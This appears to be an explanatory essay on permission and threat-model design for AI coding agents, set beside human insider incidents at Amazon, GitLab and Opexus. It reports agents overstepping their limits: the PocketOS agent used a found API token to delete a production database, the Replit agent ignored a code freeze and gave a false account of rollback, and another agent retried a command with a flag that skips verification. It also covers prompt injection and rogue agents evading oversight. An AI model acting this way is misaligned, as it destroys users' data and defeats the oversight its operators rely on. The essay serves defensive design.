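# Permission design for coding agents: guarding against mistakes and guarding against an adversary

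## Why a coding agent might do damage, and what permissions can limit

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and calls cloud services on someone's behalf. Two of the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each combines a language model, which only produces text, with a harness, an ordinary program that turns some of that text into actions on a computer. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command its user could run from a terminal.

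That access makes agents useful, but it also lets them do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several cases from the company's internal log of agents misbehaving. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a remote code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database, the live one that customers use.

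Permissions limit what an agent can access and what it may do without asking. How strict they should be depends on what we assume about the agent. It may be cooperative but sometimes wrong, it may be under the control of someone who planted instructions in the text it reads, or it may be deliberately trying to get around its limits. A safeguard that works well against mistakes can be nearly useless against an agent that is trying to bypass it.

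### One command, from proposal to execution

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to make some failing tests pass, and the model concludes that an old database table is causing the failures. It writes a command that would connect to the database and delete the table. The table still exists at this point, because the command is only text and has not been run.

In Claude Code, the harness now checks the command in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation for developers:

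1. Hooks run first. These are scripts that the user or the user's organization has written, and a hook can refuse the command outright.
2. Deny rules come next. If one matches, the command does not run, even in the mode that skips approvals.
3. Ask rules send any matching command to a person for confirmation.
4. The permission mode then applies. One mode approves almost everything that gets this far. Another, auto mode, passes most actions to a reviewer model, a separate AI model that allows or blocks them in place of a person.
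5. Allow rules approve commands that the user has cleared in advance.
6. Anything still undecided goes to a person, or to code that the developer has written to answer for one.

An approval prompt lets a person allow or refuse a single action before it runs. In recent versions of Claude Code, though, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, so by default a model would be the first to review the command to delete the table.

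The harness enforces the permission rules, and the model cannot change them. A developer's instruction such as "don't touch the database" affects what the model tries, but it doesn't change what the harness allows. However, a rule for shell commands compares the text of the command with a pattern, so it can miss the same program invoked in a different form. According to Anthropic's reference page on permissions, a deny rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

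If the command is approved anyway and the user has switched on the sandbox, the operating system limits which files and networks the command, and any program it starts, can reach. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write only inside the project's directory and connect only to approved hosts. Only the network limit matters for the table. The sandbox blocks the connection if the database's host is not on the approved list, but it does nothing more if the host is approved, because its filter checks host names and does not look inside encrypted connections.

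These checks run outside the database server, which allows or refuses a request based on the credential sent with it (the password or token that identifies an account) and what that account may do. The deletion fails if the account can only read, but succeeds if it is the developer's own administrator account. The credential therefore sets the blast radius here, the usual term for everything that one action or credential can damage. The same configuration file may hold a token for one test database and another for every database the company has.

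The remaining safeguard is recovery. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. But Anthropic notes that this covers only edits made with the agent's own file-editing tools, not changes made by shell commands. It also cannot cover a remote database. The table can be restored only if someone kept a backup that the same credential could not delete.

Course slides from UT Austin reduce the design of such systems to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. According to the slides, the limits on what it can touch should hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". This refers to the sandbox, but in the case of the table, the credential does more to enforce those limits.

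### Four causes and three kinds of agent

Mistakes are only one way an agent can do harm. A threat model is a statement of what could cause harm, by what means and with what effort. Designers build every safeguard against some threat model, even if they don't write it down. Harm can be unintentional. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a threat source as either deliberate exploitation of a weakness or "a situation and method that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability".

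How well a safeguard works depends partly on how much effort someone puts into getting past it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a standard reference in computer security, illustrates this with a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That might be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second would find the right one in less than half a second. Almost any password will stop someone who tries to open the wrong account by accident.

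For coding agents, Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions:

- Overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behavior. The agent understands what the user wants and goes further than the user authorized. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens.
- Honest mistake. The agent has its facts wrong, for example taking a shared resource for a test one. The log has a case that seems to fit: a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on the cluster and tried to delete it. The job could have been a colleague's.
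- Prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic's example is a file with an instruction to send the project's .env file, which commonly holds passwords and keys, to an outside address.
- A misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic gives no case of this and wrote that it did not see it in practice, though that was before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A coding example would be an agent that turns off logging, or loosens its own permission settings, in order to carry on unobserved.

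Permission design needs to distinguish only three kinds of agent. A mistake-prone agent tries to do what its user wants but misjudges the facts, the scope of the task or what it is authorized to do. It does not try to get around a block. This category includes both overreach and honest mistakes. A hijacked agent would otherwise cooperate with its user, but follows instructions planted by an attacker. A rogue agent works around its limits of its own accord, whatever its motive. Hijacked and rogue agents are both adversarial, meaning that their actions may be chosen to get past safeguards.

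Overreach can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Anthropic attributes the deleted remote branches to overeagerness, but it also describes the case as "a misinterpreted instruction", which sounds just as much like an honest mistake. The distinction matters little here, since the same safeguards apply to both. The overlap between overreach and the behavior of a rogue agent is more troublesome. In another logged case, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. The agent was presumably still trying to finish the deployment, which is the motive of overreach. But it chose the second command because a safeguard had stopped the first, and working around a safeguard is a mild form of what a rogue agent does.

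In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) treat overreach as a problem of authorization, separate from lack of skill and from prompt injection. They gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions outside the task's scope, such as deleting unrelated files or wiping an old backup of credentials. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was authorized to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when they removed only that statement. That figure seems to come from a small sample, because their significance test result matches what one would get if 13 of about 76 scenarios changed in the same direction. Still, the rate rose on every model they compared across agents, by 12 to 17 percentage points. Real users seldom list what they have not authorized, so the rate without the statement is probably the better guide.

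Permissions also seem to affect how often agents overstep. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that, in the same experiments, agents that proceed freely overstepped substantially more often than OpenHands, an agent framework that stops to ask before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) reports an overstepping rate of 19.5% over 10,000 runs with four agents and five models, but its scenarios were designed to elicit overstepping, so that is not the rate to expect in ordinary work.

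### Errors and opponents

Security engineers have long used the images of Murphy's computer and Satan's computer to distinguish a mistake-prone agent from an adversarial one. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, asked why researchers kept finding flaws in cryptographic protocols of only two to five messages. They attributed this to an opponent who can alter messages at will, and likened designing such protocols to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted this with what he called Murphy's computer, where a program has to withstand only random errors and mistakes.

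An agent that deletes the wrong table by mistake does so whether or not a safeguard would catch the command. If a check catches nineteen in twenty such mistakes, its miss rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, should stay near one in twenty as long as the agent and its tasks stay the same. An adversary can search for the actions that the check misses, so a miss rate measured on mistakes can understate how many of an adversary's dangerous actions will get through.

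The difference between mistakes and attacks can be overstated. Mistakes are correlated. An agent that wrongly treats its connection as the test database will do so again on its next attempt, and every copy of the same model may make the same error. An adversary's knowledge is also limited. Someone who plants an instruction in a public web page may never have seen the rules of the company whose agent reads it.

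Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that many computer systems had no real protection but did have features to prevent mistakes. Those features might be good enough that any breach was probably deliberate, but they still thought it wrong to claim that such systems provided any security. A text rule that blocks the usual form of a delete command is a feature of this kind. It is worth having because it will stop many accidents.

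One can't tell from the command that deleted the table which kind of agent produced it, because the database receives the same statement in every case. The agent may have deleted the table because it was blocking the migration (overreach), or because it mistook the production database for the test copy (honest mistake). It may have followed an instruction in a bug report comment. Or a rogue agent may have deleted the table to destroy the records in it.

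Anthropic concludes that the defense is to block the action whatever the cause. That is right for a single command, but the cause affects what the agent does next. After a refusal, a mistake-prone agent takes another route to the task or asks its user. A hijacked or rogue agent may try to achieve the same end another way, in which case the value of the first block depends on what else the agent can access.

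### Least privilege

Giving an agent less access limits the harm it can do, whatever the cause. Under the principle of least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder formulated it, every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. Their first reason was that this limits "the damage that can result from an accident or error", though people often cite the principle as a defense against attackers. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

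A coding agent ordinarily runs with its user's access. A developer's access covers months of varied work, but the agent's task may need only one directory and one test database. Narrowing the agent's access will interrupt some legitimate work, because some tasks require deleting a table, and an agent without that privilege will have to stop and ask.

Two of their other principles also apply to agents. The first is to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. An error in that list tends to make the system refuse something it should allow, which people notice quickly, whereas an error in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, possibly unnoticed. Claude Code supports either approach. Anthropic documents one mode that refuses every command that would otherwise need a prompt, and another that approves nearly everything except what a deny rule names. The second principle is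 to require two keys, held by different parties, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to cause harm. Those three causes match the mistake-prone, the hijacked and the rogue agent fairly well, though the list was written half a century before coding agents. An approval prompt works as a second key only if the person approving the action reads the prompt.

### What designers assume

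Research on agent permissions often lacks a stated threat model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and six of them defined no threat model. Among the rest, the most common adversary, in ten systems, was a "benign, but fallible, agent" subject to prompt injection, hallucination or both. This category combines agents that make mistakes with agents that an attacker has hijacked.

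Treating mistakes and attacks as one threat does no harm for some safeguards. If the credential cannot delete tables, it makes no difference whether the agent was confused or following an attacker's instructions. Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their policies by fixed code or by asking the user. The distinction matters much more when an AI model judges each action, because a model tuned on honest errors may do worse on actions that an attacker has disguised as harmless. Michael and Roesner urge designers to state their threat models and to consider a wider range of adversaries, such as malicious users of a shared agent or the company that provides it. They do not suggest considering an agent that works around its own limits, although they cite an investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as evidence of the dangers.

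## Human operators with access to production systems

Long before coding agents existed, companies had to decide how far to trust people with administrator access. Engineers who keep a production system running need access to restart servers, delete files and change databases, and that access also lets them bring the system down, by accident or on purpose. Two well-documented accidents happened four weeks apart in early 2017.

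### A mistyped command at Amazon

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files for many websites and apps. On the morning of February 28, 2017, its billing system was running slowly, and an engineer working on the problem ran a command to take a small number of servers out of service. According to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the engineer was authorized to do this and was following an established procedure. But one of the inputs was wrong, so the command removed more servers than intended.

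Those servers also supported S3's index, which records where every object in the region is stored, and the system that allocates space for new objects. S3 cannot read, list or delete anything without the index. Both systems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart. Amazon had not done one in its larger regions for many years, and it took longer than the company expected. S3 was working normally again at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command. Other Amazon services that depend on S3 failed along with it. For the first two hours, Amazon couldn't update the status of individual services on its public status page because the tool for doing so relied on S3.

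Amazon routinely removes servers, and S3 is designed to keep working when it loses some of them. But the tool let an engineer remove too much capacity too quickly. Amazon changed it to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a part of S3 below its minimum capacity. Amazon also began checking its other tools for similar gaps, and brought forward a plan to split the index into smaller parts so that a failure would affect less of S3 and a restart would take less time.

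The minimum-capacity check is the stronger of the two changes to the tool because it blocks a command based on its effect on the system, regardless of how the engineer phrased it or why. A rate limit only slows the removal of servers, so somebody still has to notice the problem and intervene in time. Both changes would also hinder an engineer who wanted to take S3 down, but only if there is no other way to remove servers and the engineer cannot change the tool's limits.

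### The wrong server at GitLab

In January 2017, the code-hosting site GitLab ran on a primary database and a secondary, a continuously updated copy that could take over if the primary failed. On the evening of January 31, heavy load made the secondary fall so far behind that the copying stopped, and engineers had to rebuild it. An engineer deleted the secondary's old data, the first step in a rebuild, but the program that was supposed to make the new copy hung without any useful message.

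According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), at about 11:30 p.m. UTC an engineer suspected that leftover files were causing the problem and decided to delete the secondary's data again, but ran the deletion on the primary. The engineer noticed and stopped it within a second or two, after about 300 GB of data had been deleted.

This was an honest mistake. The deletion was routine on one machine and disastrous on the other, so a rule based only on the command's text would have had to block it on both or neither. The suspicion about leftover files was probably wrong too. The copying program normally waits without printing anything until the primary starts sending data, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this, and the colleague who knew it wasn't around.

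The accident should have cost GitLab little, since it had several ways of getting the data back. None of them worked as planned:

- The daily backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of the database software. The backup system sent warnings by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them. When engineers looked for the backups, the storage folder was empty.
- The secondary was no help, because engineers had already wiped it in order to rebuild it.
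- GitLab's cloud provider offered snapshots of whole disks, but GitLab had not turned them on for its database servers. It had assumed that the other backups were enough.
- A daily snapshot existed for filling the test environment. It was almost 24 hours old, and GitLab had never meant it for disaster recovery.

By luck, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot for an unrelated test about six hours before the accident. GitLab restored the database from that snapshot, but the copy was on slow disks and the site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab estimates it lost around 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, all created after the snapshot was taken. The code survived because GitLab stores it separately.

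Nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them. GitLab's list of changes therefore included assigning an owner for data safety, monitoring the backups and automatically testing that they could be restored. It began taking hourly snapshots and planned to change each server's command prompt so that engineers could more easily see which machine they were on.

GitLab wanted an environment where "you can make mistakes but easily and quickly recover from them", and chose not to concentrate on stopping engineers from running dangerous commands. It argued that a safer delete command would prevent one kind of accident, but not disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. I think this is right about lost data, but GitLab's approach would not have helped Amazon much, since Amazon lost several hours of service rather than data. The approach also works only if nobody is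 attacking the backups. An engineer who wanted the data gone could delete them too, if the same credential gave access to both.

### The Akhter case

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a company that hosted databases for US federal agencies. Prosecutors call it Company-1, and a letter from the Senate HELP Committee identifies it as Opexus. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorization, and both were sentenced to prison. Opexus did not learn of those crimes when it hired them, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of its customers, found out when Sohaib was due to work on its systems. Its officials warned Opexus's head of information security that the brothers were insider threats, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was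 at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025).

The company fired both of them in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed:

- 4:50 p.m.: Sohaib's remote connection and Windows account stop working.
- 4:55 p.m.: Sohaib tries to get into the company's network and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells his brother that he is still connected.
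- 4:56 p.m.: Muneeb locks other users out of a government agency's database and then deletes it.
- 4:58 p.m.: He deletes a production database belonging to the Department of Homeland Security.
- 4:59 p.m.: He asks an AI tool how to clear the database servers' logs after deleting databases.
- 5:52 p.m.: About 96 databases are gone, many of them with records of Freedom of Information requests and sensitive investigative files.

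Both brothers have been convicted. Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out during the hearing. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia still allowed prosecutors to use his signed statement of facts at trial (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2026). A jury convicted him on May 7 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The court first set his sentencing for September 9, but the department's case page, updated on July 10, lists a sentencing on December 16, 2026 as the only upcoming hearing and doesn't say which brother it is for. The court had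 probably moved the September date, in which case neither brother has been sentenced yet.

The company cut Sohaib's access at about the moment it fired him, and his attempt to log in five minutes later failed, but Muneeb's access lasted for at least another hour. Muneeb deleted a database every 35 seconds on average, so cutting him off ten minutes after the first deletion would have saved roughly 80 of the 96. To save them all, the company would have had to close both accounts before telling either brother he was fired.

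Faster revocation would not have stopped all of the misuse. On February 1, more than two weeks before the firing, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Sohaib, who still had his job and his access, looked it up in the commission's database and gave it to him. The password was then used to break into the person's email. Least privilege is the relevant safeguard, because few employees need to read a complainant's password. Arguably, the system should never have stored it in readable form.

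The brothers also tried to destroy the evidence. Muneeb asked the AI tool about clearing logs a second time at 5:44 p.m., and three days later someone reinstalled the operating system on both men's work laptops. Enough evidence survived for prosecutors to time the deletions to the minute. Some of it came from a recording the brothers had apparently forgotten about. Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime*, citing Ars Technica, reports that the human resources department was recording the meeting in which it fired them, and that the recording continued after they forgot to leave the call.

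No company should count on that. The usual safeguard is to copy each log entry immediately to a separate system that the operators cannot alter. A log on the same server may be good enough for finding out how an accident happened, because nobody is trying to erase it. Against someone like Muneeb, a log's reliability depends on how well it is separated from the accounts it records, and even a well-separated log only records the deletion and does not prevent it.

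### Limiting people without locking them out

Engineers need access to production systems to fix problems, even though that access lets them cause damage by mistake or on purpose. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Adkins, Beyer, Blankinship and colleagues at Google, describes several ways to reduce this risk while still giving engineers the access they need. Most of them help against both error and malice, but usually more against one than the other.

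Separation of duties divides a sensitive job between roles so that no one can complete it alone. For example, the engineer who writes a change may be barred from releasing it, and a database administrator may have no access to the database's backups. This is mainly a defense against malice. Separating access to backups also protects against error, because someone who wipes the wrong database cannot wipe its backups by the same mistake. Having a second engineer release a change catches errors only if that engineer reviews it first.

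Two-person approval, which Google calls multi-party authorization, requires a colleague to approve a particular action before it goes ahead. It guards against both mistakes and malice. A second engineer at GitLab might have asked which server the deletion was for, and a saboteur acting alone would have to persuade or deceive a colleague. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access after an outage involving its coding agent Kiro.

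The weak point is the approver, who needs enough information to judge the request. The book also warns that approval is worth little where people cannot comfortably say no. On the evening of GitLab's outage, part of the database load came from a job deleting a GitLab employee's account after a careless review. A troll had reported the employee for abuse, and GitLab's system for handling such reports made it easy to overlook whose account it was, so the deletion was scheduled by accident.

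Approval also fails if the requester and the approver are working together. On February 1, the brothers could have approved each other's requests. On February 18, approval would probably have stopped Muneeb, because his brother's account no longer worked and other colleagues had no reason to help.

Temporary access gives an engineer extra privileges that expire after a limited period, such as an on-call shift or a single repair. This shortens the time in which a mistake can do serious damage. An engineer who has no administrator rights for most of the day cannot delete a production database then by typing into the wrong window. Temporary access also helps against malice because it ends unless someone renews it, so the organization does not have to remember to remove it, as Opexus had to with Muneeb's permanent access. But it would have helped Opexus only if Muneeb's access had expired before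 the meeting, and someone who has already decided to do harm can do a lot of it in an hour.

All these restrictions can get in the way during an emergency. The approver may be asleep, or the system that grants access may itself be down. Break-glass access lets an engineer bypass the normal checks in such cases. The book recommends restricting it to the few people responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. If anything, break-glass access makes mistakes more likely, since people use it under pressure and without the usual checks. The monitoring mostly guards against malice, because an employee who knows that others will review each use has a reason not to invent an emergency.

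Google combines several of these ideas in Zero Touch Production, which aims to stop engineers from changing production systems directly by hand. Instead, automation makes each change, software checks it beforehand, or an engineer uses audited break-glass access. Engineers often send commands through a proxy program instead of logging in to the server. The proxy can check whether the engineer has permission, require a second person's approval, limit how many machines restart at once, and record the request.

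Google estimates that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. The figure is Google's own and includes outages that would still have happened in a milder form. The approach would not have helped with the other 87%, since manual changes are only one cause of outages. It suits cases like the S3 outage, in which someone ran a valid command with a wrong input and no software checked it first. There is no comparable estimate for malice. The proxy also helps against malice, because it keeps its records away from the server and gives the engineer fewer ways in. But it is an attractive target, since anyone who takes control of it can reach everything behind it.

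### How far an agent resembles an employee

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has said that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. That seems a sensible starting point. A coding agent with an engineer's credential can delete the same databases as the engineer, and a check that stops capacity from being reduced below a set minimum works the same way for both. But some safeguards for staff rely on facts about people that are not true of agents.

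Human operators have something to lose if they misuse their access. Sohaib Akhter faces up to 21 years in prison, and an engineer who misuses break-glass access may lose a job and a reputation. An agent cannot be sued or imprisoned. Legal responsibility stays with people and companies, who may not have known what the agent was doing. Audits therefore lose much of their deterrent effect, although they still help people find out what happened and repair the damage. Developers can train a model to be careful, but training is not a penalty, and it may fail in exactly the cases where a penalty would matter. The threat of punishment doesn't reliably deter humans either, since the Akhters had already received prison sentences for similar crimes.

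People are also slow. Muneeb's 96 deletions took him almost an hour, and a company that was watching could have cut him off partway through. An agent could put the same deletions in one script and finish as fast as the server allowed, perhaps before anyone had read the first alert. Agents therefore need a deliberate rate limit to replace the one that human slowness provides. It needs to apply to the account or to the system under threat, because a limit on each session does little if the agent can run fifty sessions at once. Revoking access is also harder when an agent has many copies. Opexus missed one of the two accounts it had to close, and a company that runs hundreds of copies may have to find and cancel every credential they hold.

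The difference that worries me most is in approval. Two engineers have different training and habits, so one may notice what the other missed, whereas two copies of one model may miss the same things. As an illustration, if two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, 1% of those actions get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the misses have a correlation of *r*, the rate is 0.01 + 0.09*r*. This is 5.5% when *r* is 0.5 and 10% when *r* is 1, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. *r* isn't necessarily 1 for two reviewers running on the same model, since they may have different instructions and see different information.

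Google's book describes a similar weakness in two-person approval among humans. If all the approvers use the same kind of company computer, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several and then supply both the request and the approval. One remedy is to require confirmation from a separate and better-protected type of device. For agents, the equivalent would be confirmation from a different model, a fixed rule or a person. A different model is the weakest of these, since models trained on similar text may still make some of the same mistakes.

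Agents are easier to restrict than employees in some respects. An employee might be insulted by a credential that covers one database and expires in an hour, but this isn't a concern with an agent. A company can run a model through thousands of practice tasks before giving it access to a production system, which would be impractical with a new engineer. Engineers often keep broad, permanent access because requesting it for every job is tedious. Software can make those requests for an agent, although someone still has to decide which to grant.

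It's less obvious where a coding agent belongs in a scheme like Zero Touch Production, which uses automation in preference to people. Automation there means ordinary software that engineers have reviewed and tested, and that does much the same thing each time it runs. A coding agent is also software, but it writes new commands for each task and can pick the wrong server, much as GitLab's engineer did. It should therefore count as a person, and a separate program should check its changes before they reach production.

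## Agents that took down production systems: PocketOS and Amazon Cost Explorer

In two widely reported cases, a coding agent changed a production system without a separate check on the change. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database. Four months earlier, according to the Financial Times, an agent at Amazon decided to delete and rebuild the environment behind Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud bills. Amazon blames the resulting outage on an engineer's access settings.

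### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Most of what is known about the deletion comes from the founder, Jer Crane. As Crane tells it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, events went as follows:

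1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It went looking for an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
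4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. Railway's server accepted the token and carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Its backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds.

Accounts differ on the date and on how much was lost. Crane's post, published on Saturday, April 25, dates the deletion to "yesterday afternoon", or Friday, April 24. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the same date, while Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, puts it a day later. The 30 hours in many headlines are the time from the deletion to Crane's post. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describes them as a 30-hour outage. But by the time Crane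 posted, customers were working again from the three-month-old copy, and he had spent the day helping them rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the missing data that weekend, so the recent data was gone for about two days. Leib reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of his dated Monday, April 27, but time zones could explain the difference. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes, but they are counting from when they got in touch with each other. Abdelwahab wrote in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back. Reports of three months of lost data describe the situation before the recovery.

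The agent overreached by deleting anything at all and by using a token that nobody had given it. It probably also made an honest mistake about which system it was deleting from. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume was shared with production. That is weak evidence, because a model's later explanation of an action is not a record of how it chose that action, and Live Science notes that agents can write what will appease the user. Still, it is more plausible that the agent guessed wrong than that it meant to destroy the live database.

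Agents had used other people's tokens before. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not enough to affect its decision to release the model. According to The American Bazaar, the model used somebody else's GitHub token in one test, and in another it reached off-limits systems with a Slack token from its environment.

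### Which safeguards were in place

The agent's written rules prohibited guessing, and prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Crane says these rules match Cursor's system prompt (the standing instructions that Cursor gives the model) and PocketOS's own project rules. The git rule did not literally cover the deletion, because git manages versions of code and has nothing to do with Railway's volumes. The agent read the rule more sensibly, as covering any destructive action, but only when explaining the deletion afterward. Nothing outside the model enforced the rules, so they could not prevent this deletion, though they may have prevented other accidents that nobody heard about.

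Replit, a company whose agent builds apps from plain-language requests, had shown the same weakness in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing the agent and had told it to change nothing during a code freeze. Fortune reported that the agent deleted his production database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data. The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr identified the agent's direct access to production data as the biggest problem. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was using one database for previews, testing and production. Replit then separated the databases, and it says the agent now cannot modify the production database, whatever its instructions are. The agent can still affect production indirectly,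 because changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted table, carry over when the user publishes the app.

PocketOS's token had the broadest scope Railway offers. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token can do anything its owner is allowed to do, in every project. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access. Abdelwahab countered that Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

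Railway's narrower tokens restrict which projects a program can reach, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do there, so that a token for managing domains could not delete a volume. A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But PocketOS presumably needed this token for the domains of its live service, and a token for the production project might have been able to delete the production volume too. A limit on operations would have stopped the deletion whichever project the token covered. Other customers have wanted similar limits. On Railway's forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether the company offered read-only tokens, and another user later wrote that they would be reassuring when working with AI agents.

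PocketOS kept staging and production separate, and the agent was working in staging, but the token was valid in both. It's unclear whether the two environments shared the volume or the agent had the wrong volume's ID. In either case, the database would have survived if no credential the agent could access had worked in production. Railway lets administrators restrict an environment, but the restriction applies only to members who are not administrators, so a token with the founder's own rights would presumably have bypassed it.

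The safeguard that would have helped most already existed on Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems. A volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, the server checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second login factor if the user has set one up. It then schedules the deletion and emails the administrators, and anyone with the right access can cancel before it runs. The agent's request went through an older route that had no delay, as a Railway employee confirmed in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* PocketOS might still have gone down for a while, but Crane noticed the deletion and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so with the 48-hour window he could have undone it almost immediately.

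Even the newer code that Abdelwahab published deletes a volume immediately if the caller does not ask for a delay or if the request lacks the user's identity. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse whatever the rules do not explicitly permit, missing information should lead to a delay instead. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API, the interface through which programs send it commands. When a customer accidentally replaced a database volume in May, Railway's support explained that the delay applies to deleted volumes, not wiped ones (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*).

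Crane complained that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data. Railway's *Backups* still includes the warning he quoted, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which suggests that Railway still had them.

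A separate copy therefore existed, and it probably saved PocketOS from losing three months of bookings. It did little to reduce the disruption that weekend, because Crane did not know about it, and 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. In 2017, GitLab's engineers knew about several backups but found that none worked as planned. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now recommends practicing a restore before an emergency, and describes a continuous archive of the database in separate storage. Either would have shortened the disruption for PocketOS, provided the token could not also delete the archive.

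### Who was to blame

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He accused Cursor of advertising ineffective protections against destructive commands, and listed earlier cases. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent then ran more commands. He thought Railway's failures were worse because they were part of the platform's design and put every customer at risk. He left the model's share of the responsibility for a later post.

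Cooper's statement to ABC News, which Leib quotes, describes a "rogue customer AI" that someone had given a token with full permissions. The statement emphasizes the roles of the agent and the customer, although Cooper also acknowledged that the older route lacked the delay. "Rogue" is misleading if it means an agent that works around its limits, because this one met no limit on deleting volumes. The closest it came to working around a limit was looking for another credential after it ran into a problem with the one it had.

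Other people blamed the customer. A commenter on Railway's forum wrote that users should be fine as long as they don't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". PocketOS could have avoided the loss that way, but Crane says nothing warned him what the token could do and he would never have stored it if he had known. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss.

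Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, so it is hard to judge Cursor's share of the blame. If it was, someone approved the request. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that it belonged to production.

Railway probably deserves the largest share of the blame. A faulty script with the same token could have deleted the volume just as quickly, and Railway had already built the remedy for people who used its website. Its repairs were quick and well chosen. The title of Abdelwahab's post is more doubtful, because the two policies then available in the Guardrails product restrict public web addresses and public network connections, and neither affects deletion.

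### Kiro and Cost Explorer

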